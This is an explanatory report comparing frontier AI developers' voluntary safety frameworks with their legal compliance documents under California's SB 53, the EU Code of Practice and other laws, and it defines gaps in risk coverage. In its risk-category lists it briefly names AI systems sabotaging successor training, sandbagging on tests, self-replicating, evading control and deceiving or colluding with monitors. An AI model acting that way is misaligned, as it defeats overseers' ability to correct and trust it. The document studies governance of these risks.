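# Risks that fall between AI developers' safety frameworks and their regulatory compliance documents

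## Safety frameworks and compliance documents

The companies that build the most capable AI models describe how they handle severe risks from those models in two kinds of document. An internal safety framework is a policy that a developer writes for itself and adopts voluntarily. A compliance document is one it publishes, or sends to a regulator, because a law requires it. Both deal with dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control, and they often describe the same tests and safeguards, but some risks are not fully covered in either. The two kinds of document differ in who can change the text and in what happens when the company departs from it.

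Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a well-known internal safety framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP. Version 3.4 has been current since 8 July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed the main procedures. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a counterpart called the *Preparedness Framework*, or PF. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can read both policies and complain about a breach, but neither policy gives them power to punish one.

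The matching compliance documents are Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF). These are also public, but regulators can hold each company to its document.

### From voluntary policies to law

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and were loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic also promised to pause development if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes the 2023 policy as the first framework of its kind.

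At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. In February 2025, before the next summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and pointed to a "beta" version of the PF. That version allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did, for a total of 12, and describe these voluntary policies as a foundation for the laws that followed.

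*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the research organisation METR for laboratory staff, sets out the European and Californian rules. A legal briefing on Mondaq compares the American state laws, including the newest, from Illinois. Whether the laws cover a developer depends mainly on how much computation went into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

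| Law | Timing | Developers it applies to | Main duty concerning frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Code signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Those who used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model deployed in the EU | Assess and manage systemic risks |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers publish a framework and follow it |
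| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A more detailed framework than California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; framework duty from 1 January 2028 | Same compute and revenue lines as California | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and update it yearly |

The European compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it covers more models. The Mondaq briefing says a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The briefing interprets the three state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

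Developers of general-purpose AI models must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Code explains what they can do to satisfy the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of those models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines as saying that such a company may face more requests for information.

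### The papers about particular models

Safety frameworks describe a company's general practices. Several other documents report what the company found about a particular model or during a particular period, and these can cover risks that the framework omits.

When developers launch a model, they publish a system card that describes its capabilities, the safety tests and their results. System cards began as a voluntary practice, but the new state laws require a transparency report at release. In Illinois, a system card can serve as that report if it contains the required information.

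Anthropic added Risk Reports to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. They appear every three to six months and cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. A system card focuses mainly on one model, whereas in a Risk Report Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Developers also send two kinds of document to officials. Signatories of the Code of Practice send model reports to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Williams and Freund observe that a Risk Report looks broadly consistent with what both offices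 expect to receive. If so, a developer could use the same analysis for a voluntary publication and both legal filings.

### How one document became two

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow "a frontier AI framework". The law does not require this to be a second framework, so a company could in principle use its existing voluntary policy to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest cases of developers that chose to have separate documents.

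Anthropic published the FCF in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic said the FCF would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and state what the company believes best practice should be, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Anthropic now makes the same distinction in the RSP, writing that the policy may meet some regulatory requirements but is "not designed to be comprehensive", that it wants to keep the text focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, and that it will address any further or differing legal duties in separate documents. That wording was already in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, and remains after three more revisions.

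Part of the reason is that SB 53 and Anthropic's RSP use "catastrophic risk" differently. SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds of harm. Anthropic says in a footnote to the RSP that it uses the phrase in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A company would have trouble keeping its own meaning and obeying the statute under a single definition.

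OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. OpenAI states in the document that it is the company's frontier AI framework under Californian law. The same text is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code, which implies that OpenAI has a fuller, unpublished European version. The Mondaq briefing calls the document a voluntary governance structure, which understates its legal role. SB 53 had been in force for nearly five months when the document was published, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement which document had served as its Californian framework until then.

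OpenAI's reasons resemble Anthropic's. According to OpenAI (2026), the PF "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the FGF applies the relevant parts of that approach to particular legal obligations. In the FGF, OpenAI adds that the PF may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. It says the FGF meets "baseline legal requirements" and leaves anything further to the PF.

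Recent events support this, at least on the question of which document guides decisions about new models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the PF's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the PF.

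### The penalty for breaking one's own framework

Developers also have a legal incentive to split the documents, though neither company mentioned it when announcing its compliance document. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The statute lists the topics a framework must address but leaves the developer considerable freedom over the substance, so the company writes many of the rules that the state can fine it for breaking.

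Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic finished one round of model evaluations three days after the RSP's three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company reported both lapses in a review of the policy's first year, which remains on its page of RSP versions (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that they posed minimal risk and lengthened the evaluation interval to six months. If the deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, the late round could have counted as a violation, though the penalty would presumably have been small.

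If a company has only one document, every ambitious sentence in it is a possible liability, and a careful lawyer would advise deleting it. With two documents, the company can keep the binding one close to what the statute requires and put its ambitions in a voluntary policy that it can revise when it likes. Anthropic, for example, has issued five versions of the RSP since February 2026. One benefit is that a company may be willing to write down aims that it would never accept as legal duties, but a promise found only in the voluntary policy probably lies outside the penalty.

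The boundary between a developer's voluntary practices and its legal framework is not entirely clear. SB 53 separately penalises certain false or misleading statements, and a developer that misdescribed its voluntary practices might be penalised under that provision. Kodama and Chen also give violations of a developer's "published safety policy" as a possible example of non-compliance, without distinguishing policies the company has designated as its legal framework from those it has not.

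A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine. Still, the size of the fine alone seems a weak reason to redesign a safety policy.

There is no direct evidence that the penalty has made frameworks narrower, and the changes that might suggest it have other explanations. OpenAI narrowed the PF in April 2025, before California enacted SB 53 that September. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved the risk of manipulation out of the framework and said it would handle that risk through terms of service and monitoring.

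The timing of Anthropic's changes fits the suspicion better. In February 2026, about two months after the FCF appeared, version 3.0 of the RSP dropped nuclear and radiological risks along with its references to cyber operations, all of which the FCF covers. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy. They guess that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe, and they note that cyber operations had never been a formal category in the RSP, only a capability under assessment. The same revision added a category for sabotage by AI systems, which is hard to explain if Anthropic was simply trying to limit its liability. The FCF may have made the removals easier, since it still covered the dropped risks, but nothing Anthropic has published confirms this.

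Version 3.0 also removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company dropped this prominent commitment within two months of SB 53 taking effect, although in December it had praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic openly explained that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers setting the pace, a concern unrelated to the statute. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment had always contained an escape clause. They also report a second justification, which is that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. It seems that strict promises can distort a company's behaviour even when no regulator enforces them.

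OpenAI, by contrast, took manipulation out of the PF, but a year later the FGF listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk because the EU Code requires signatories to assess and manage it. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

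## Which risks each document covers

Several risks, including harmful manipulation, appear in a company's compliance document but not in its internal safety framework. Automated AI research may appear in the framework but not in the compliance document. Whether a document covers a risk depends on the kinds of risk it lists and on its severity threshold, the amount of harm above which a risk counts. Anthropic and OpenAI took most of the categories in their compliance documents from the laws, so the legal definitions explain much of the difference in coverage.

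### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk". Under the statute, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale. Either of these amounts is enough:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
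- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
- does something, also without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
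- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. It excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a large general-purpose model. It also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the US federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

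An incident must meet every part of the definition, so the law covers less than the list of dangers might suggest. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, directs the attack himself and causes $2 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm is large enough, but the attack would probably fall outside the definition because a human supervised it. Kodama and Chen therefore summarise this part of the law as covering autonomous cyberattacks. The rule for CBRN weapons is different because it covers models that help a human.

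The exclusion for public information is hard to apply. A model could combine public facts from hundreds of papers into a working plan that may not be available in a similar form anywhere else. A developer that read the exclusion broadly could leave out much of the help a model might give someone building a weapon.

The definition also applies only to frontier models, meaning those above the law's compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below the threshold even though US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must write a yearly report to help the state decide whether to change the thresholds.

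### The EU's specified risks and its open list

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no threshold equivalent to the 50 people or the $1 billion.

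Measure 2.1 of the Code of Practice gives signatories two ways to identify systemic risks, and they must use both. One is a fixed list in Appendix 1.4. It contains four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN: a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to develop.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
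- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The Code's list is broader than California's in several places. Its cyber category includes attacks that a criminal directs and a model enables, and its CBRN category includes accidents. The Code also lists manipulation, which has no counterpart in SB 53. But SB 53 specifically lists theft or extortion by an unsupervised model. A signatory of the Code would have to treat that as a form of loss of control or identify it by the Code's other route.

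That other route is open-ended. A signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model, considering each of the five kinds of harm in the Act. It draws on general evidence, such as the research literature, and on incidents and experience with similar models. It then analyses each risk's nature, such as how quickly the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also analyses the risk's sources, which include the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and the tools and access that people give it. Finally, it decides which risks are systemic. Appendix 1 suggests candidates well beyond weapons and cyberattacks, such as harm to public mental health and the concentration of power.

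A signatory may therefore have to consider risks beyond the four specified. But each signatory makes the final judgement about its own model, so two with similar models could list different risks.

### Anthropic's RSP and FCF

In the RSP, Anthropic sets four thresholds, each with safeguards that the company plans and recommendations for the whole industry:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.
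- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model can replace the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.
- Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research and development: AI systems can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

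Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, so the policy doesn't define it by a number of deaths or dollars. The threshold for novel weapons gives the clearest indication of scale, since it concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In April 2026, Anthropic still described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, it lowered the scale and defined the capability more precisely. Anthropic now considers a team with millions of dollars and well-trained scientists that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

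The threshold for automated research is the most detailed and has changed the most. It applies in principle to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a major reason.

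"Twice as fast" here means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years therefore produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and progress would have to produce roughly that gain in a single year to count as twice as fast.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the overall rate of progress has to rise. If AI tools only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, the threshold would not be crossed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without those tools. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems. AI could therefore do a very large share of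 AI research without triggering this part of the policy, unless it could replace the whole research staff.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must analyse at least the threats covered by these four thresholds and explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. It could therefore add another risk to a report without amending the policy.

The FCF has a different list. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added harmful manipulation to the description of the FCF on its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its safety practices. The list now contains all four of the Code's specified risks. Anthropic probably made the change because of European law, since SB 53 does not include manipulation and enforcement of the EU rules was due to begin in August 2026.

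Neither description of the FCF mentions automated research. Anthropic may cover it under loss of control, because the Code lists self-improvement as a possible source of that risk.

### OpenAI's PF and FGF

OpenAI's voluntary policy, the PF, sets a numerical severity threshold far higher than the one in California's SB 53. The PF covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial figure is at least 200 times the one in SB 53, although it covers all economic damage, not only property damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms.

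Severity is only one of five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a "Tracked Category", the kind it measures for every covered deployment:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which frontier AI could cause the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold above.
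- Net new: people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has begun.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these tests. The measurability test is the most debatable, because a risk that could kill millions would not qualify if nobody knew how to measure it.

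Three categories currently pass. Each has a "High" threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and a "Critical" threshold, for those that create a new kind of danger without precedent:

- Biological and chemical: at High, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. At Critical, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.
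- Cybersecurity: at High, a model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. At Critical, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.
- AI self-improvement: at High, a model is as useful as a capable mid-career research engineer working for every OpenAI researcher. At Critical, it is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

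Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not pass the tests can become "Research Categories". OpenAI commits to studying the threats, developing ways to measure them and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five of these categories:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use
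- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or colluding with the systems that monitor a model
- nuclear and radiological threats

Before April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grouped self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication in one tracked category, "Model Autonomy". In the April 2025 version, which is the latest published, OpenAI separated them and, of the three, kept only self-improvement as a tracked category.

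OpenAI organises the FGF around the Code's four specified risks, under the same names, and fits California's list into them. The FGF's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 has nearly the same wording but treats such conduct separately from evading human control.

The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's definition of systemic risk in the FGF includes the risk that a model contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses", with no mention of injuries. If terrorists used a model's help to release a chemical that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200, the incident would be well above the statutory threshold but far below OpenAI's figure for deaths.

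The difference probably has little legal effect. OpenAI puts the word "including" before its figures, so they are examples rather than limits. It also states that "systemic" risks in the FGF mean both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the AI Act, so the statutory definition still applies. The shorter wording would matter more if OpenAI's staff used 50 deaths as a threshold for deciding which scenarios to study. Nothing in the FGF indicates that they do, and the simplest explanation for the wording is loose paraphrasing.

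The FGF sets risk tiers, which are the capability levels against which OpenAI assesses a model. For CBRN risks, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the PF's High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical threats almost word for word. Tier 3 for cyber offence does the same with the PF's Critical threshold. So although one document covers harms to more than 50 people and the other covers harms to thousands, OpenAI uses largely the same capability levels for both in these areas.

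### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' voluntary frameworks of 2025 covered different sets of risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also included an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind added manipulation about five months after OpenAI removed a similar category from the PF. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (version 1.1, July 2025) was much narrower, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) had two broad headings, malicious use (including CBRN and cyber weapons) and loss of control.

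These lists may no longer be complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all three companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, adds that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The RSP's plain-meaning definition of catastrophic risk can be criticized for lacking a quantitative threshold, at least for severity.

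A framework's title doesn't reliably show its purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft's "Frontier Governance Framework" among companies' safety policies. OpenAI later gave the same name to its compliance document.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with both parts of Measure 2.1 of the EU Code, the specified risks and the open-ended process. It also includes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but lists no framework for them. The comparison now needs correcting. For Anthropic, it uses version 2.2 of the RSP, which the company has since rewritten. That version had no threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and its weapons thresholds still included nuclear and radiological weapons. For OpenAI, it uses the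 version of the PF described above, so that part is less out of date.

More importantly, the comparison dates from November 2025, before either the FCF or the FGF existed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks omit harmful manipulation, but both companies now list it in their compliance documents, along with the other three risks that the Code specifies. The open-ended part of Measure 2.1 has had less visible effect. OpenAI writes in the FGF that it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks, but it currently addresses only the four categories in the Code. Anthropic's description of the FCF lists no others either.

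### The documents side by side

The table shows which risks each law or document covers, not how thoroughly a company assesses them. "Tracked" and "Research" are the PF's two kinds of category, and the FCF column follows Anthropic's July 2026 description.

| Risk | SB 53 | EU Code | RSP | FCF | PF | FGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
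| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Research | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| Loss of control, including sabotage by AI | If a model evades control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | As a source of loss of control | Yes | Not mentioned | Tracked | As a source of loss of control |
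| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Not separately | No | Not mentioned | No | Under loss of control |
| Other risks | No | Through the open-ended process | At Anthropic's discretion | None mentioned | If they pass the tests | None listed |
| Severity threshold | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No figure | Plain meaning, no figure | SB 53's definition applies | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "50 fatalities" or $1 billion, as examples |

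Cyber offence is the clearest example of a risk that only one of Anthropic's two frameworks covers. The FCF commits Anthropic to assess it, while the RSP has no cyber threshold and does not require Anthropic to discuss cyberattacks in its Risk Reports. Anthropic says on the Transparency Hub that it also studies cybersecurity outside the RSP, and it restricts high-risk uses such as searching for software vulnerabilities, with exceptions for professionals it has approved. Both of OpenAI's documents cover cyber offence.

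Similarly, both companies' compliance documents list nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. Their voluntary policies omit these risks, except that the PF assigns nuclear threats to research.

Automated AI research shows the opposite pattern, though less clearly. Both companies set a detailed threshold for it in their voluntary policies, but SB 53 does not list it. If AI systems made research ten times faster and nobody was harmed in an incident of a listed kind, California's definition would not apply. OpenAI's FGF mentions self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control, but the tiers for that category describe a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive or evade monitoring. None of them measures how much research has sped up, which is one way a model can reach the PF's Critical threshold. If Anthropic's FCF has no threshold of its own for automated research, then the companies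 can change their most precise public commitments on this risk without breaking a legally binding framework. Anthropic revised its voluntary threshold twice between April and July 2026.

Sabotage by an AI system is harder to compare across the documents because they use related words for different events. Anthropic's RSP covers sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, such as a model secretly interfering with the training of its successor. SB 53 covers a model that evades its developer's control, but only where the risk is of mass casualties or enormous property damage from a single incident. Interference with training might hurt nobody for years, and a developer could reasonably doubt whether the eventual harm would belong to the same incident. Anthropic names AI sabotage in its compliance document, the FCF, which may therefore go further than the Californian definition requires.

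Anthropic has also proposed a list of risks for future legislation. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) would require frontier developers to test models for a defined set of catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists these risks as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. Anthropic cited its model Mythos Preview in support of the proposal, as the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The proposal covers cyber offence, which is missing from the RSP's thresholds, and automated research, which is missing from SB 53. It does not include harmful manipulation or nuclear weapons.

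## What counts as a gap between the documents

A coverage gap is a risk that neither kind of document covers. Anthropic's RSP does not cover cyberattacks but its FCF does, so someone who read only the RSP would mistake them for a gap.

To put this exactly, let R be all the risks that a developer's models pose, I the risks that its internal safety framework covers, and C the risks that its compliance documents cover. The coverage gap, G, is whatever lies in R but in neither I nor C:

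G = R − (I ∪ C)

Suppose a company's models pose five risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and mass fraud. Its internal framework covers biological weapons and automated research. Its compliance documents cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Together the documents cover every risk except mass fraud, so G contains only mass fraud. Cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research are one-sided differences, because exactly one kind of document covers each. The company has still committed to dealing with these three risks, but which kind of document covers a risk affects who can hold the company to that commitment.

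A document covers a risk when it commits the developer to identify the risk, assess it against a stated level, mitigate it and make someone responsible for it. The text of the EU Code of Practice in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes all four commitments. Signatories identify systemic risks, define measurable tiers for them, put mitigations in place and assign responsibilities at every level from the board to the operational teams.

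R is the hardest of the sets to fill in. If it were the developer's own list of risks, the gap would be empty by definition. Safety frameworks also often leave the definition of risk and the reasons for their thresholds implicit, whereas international risk-management standards call for systematic and comprehensive identification, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). An outsider therefore needs an independent list. One option is the MIT taxonomy of 24 types of AI risk, which *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses to study 684 federal documents. Another is the set of candidate risks in the Code's first appendix.

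The result also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. A company that lists "CBRN" appears to cover nuclear weapons, but an assessor who checks nuclear and biological weapons separately may reach a different answer for each.

### Problems that resemble a gap

Coverage is partial when a document names a risk but lacks at least one of the four elements. Hung and colleagues made a similar distinction with a three-point scale. A document scored 2 if it mentioned a risk in no more than a few sentences and described no specific measures. It scored 3 only if it set out measures with clear procedures, which typically took at least a paragraph. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. Nine documents mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, but only one covered them in detail. The researchers used a language model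 to score the documents, so some scores may be wrong, but counting mentions alone would clearly have made the coverage look much deeper than it was.

Strictly, a risk that every document covers only partly is still in G. This is a milder problem than complete omission, because the company has recognised the risk and mainly needs to finish the entry. Two partial entries can also complete each other. If the internal framework sets a threshold and the compliance document adds safeguards and names someone responsible, the company has promised all four things, and calling the risk uncovered would be pedantic.

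Residual risk is what remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. OpenAI says in the FGF that it considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm and allows a safety margin. It then records why it finds the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. A risk that goes through this process is covered even if much of it remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while a second risk, equally harmful but missing from every document, has a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent. Only the second is in the gap, although the first is 50 times more likely. A risk in the gap can therefore be smaller than one the documents cover, but the company has not committed itself to checking how large the uncovered risk is.

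A breach, unlike a gap, occurs when a document covers a risk but the developer fails to do what it promised there. The Code distinguishes between the two when it requires signatories to assess their own frameworks at least once a year. Each signatory must look for failures of "adequacy", where its processes don't suit the risks (for example, because a risk is missing), and failures of "adherence", where it didn't follow those processes (for example, because it skipped a test).

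A gap can still be unlawful if the law required the developer to cover the missing risk. A large developer whose framework left out autonomous cyberattacks would probably violate SB 53, even if it fully followed that framework.

R also contains risks that nobody has thought of. These belong to G by definition, but comparing texts cannot reveal them. A developer can only commit to looking for them. Signatories of the Code, for example, must include open-ended testing in their model evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that the RSP at the time specified no measures for identifying new kinds of risk before deployment. It added that Anthropic had other programmes that could help, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rewards for people who report flaws.

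### Why risks fall outside every document

The simplest cause of a gap is that no document lists the type of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's framework 18 per cent for its classification of known risks. Meta had not justified its short list, which omitted loss of control, persuasion, and nuclear and radiological risks, among others. An assessor would also have to check Meta's compliance documents before calling any of these omissions a coverage gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples of prominent risks that existing frameworks across the industry emphasise less.

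A document may also list the relevant kind of risk but set a severity threshold that a particular harm does not reach. Small harms that add up are the difficult case because SB 53 considers only the harm from a single incident.

Gaps also arise when a document leaves out a stage of the model's life. A model can do harm during training, testing or internal use, as well as after release. The Code applies to a model's whole life, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes development and storage. OpenAI, however, says its FGF processes apply to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

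Compute and revenue thresholds leave out whole models and developers. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and one had revenue of $600 million last year and the other $400 million. Under SB 53, only the first must publish and follow a framework. The second must still publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but neither duty requires it to assess or reduce particular risks. If it has no voluntary policy and no other law applies, I and C are both empty and every risk its model poses is in the gap. In the findings that open the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, the California legislature says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need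 more legislation.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried instead that the EU's compute threshold would cover too many models. They had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, they listed changing the threshold as one possible remedy. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on the most advanced models, but would leave more models outside the rules.

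Finally, some harm arises only from several models or developers together. Suppose five companies each release a model with a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and each company accepts anything below 0.5 per cent. All five models pass, but if the chances are independent, the combined chance is about 2 per cent a year, roughly four times the limit each company set for its own model. Anthropic says in its RSP that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers and not on one.

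Joint harm is hard to fit into the definition of a gap, because R contains the risks that one developer's models pose. It seems best for R to include any harm to which those models would "materially contribute", a phrase SB 53 also uses. The Code partly does this by listing collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, but each signatory assesses only the risks that stem from its own model.

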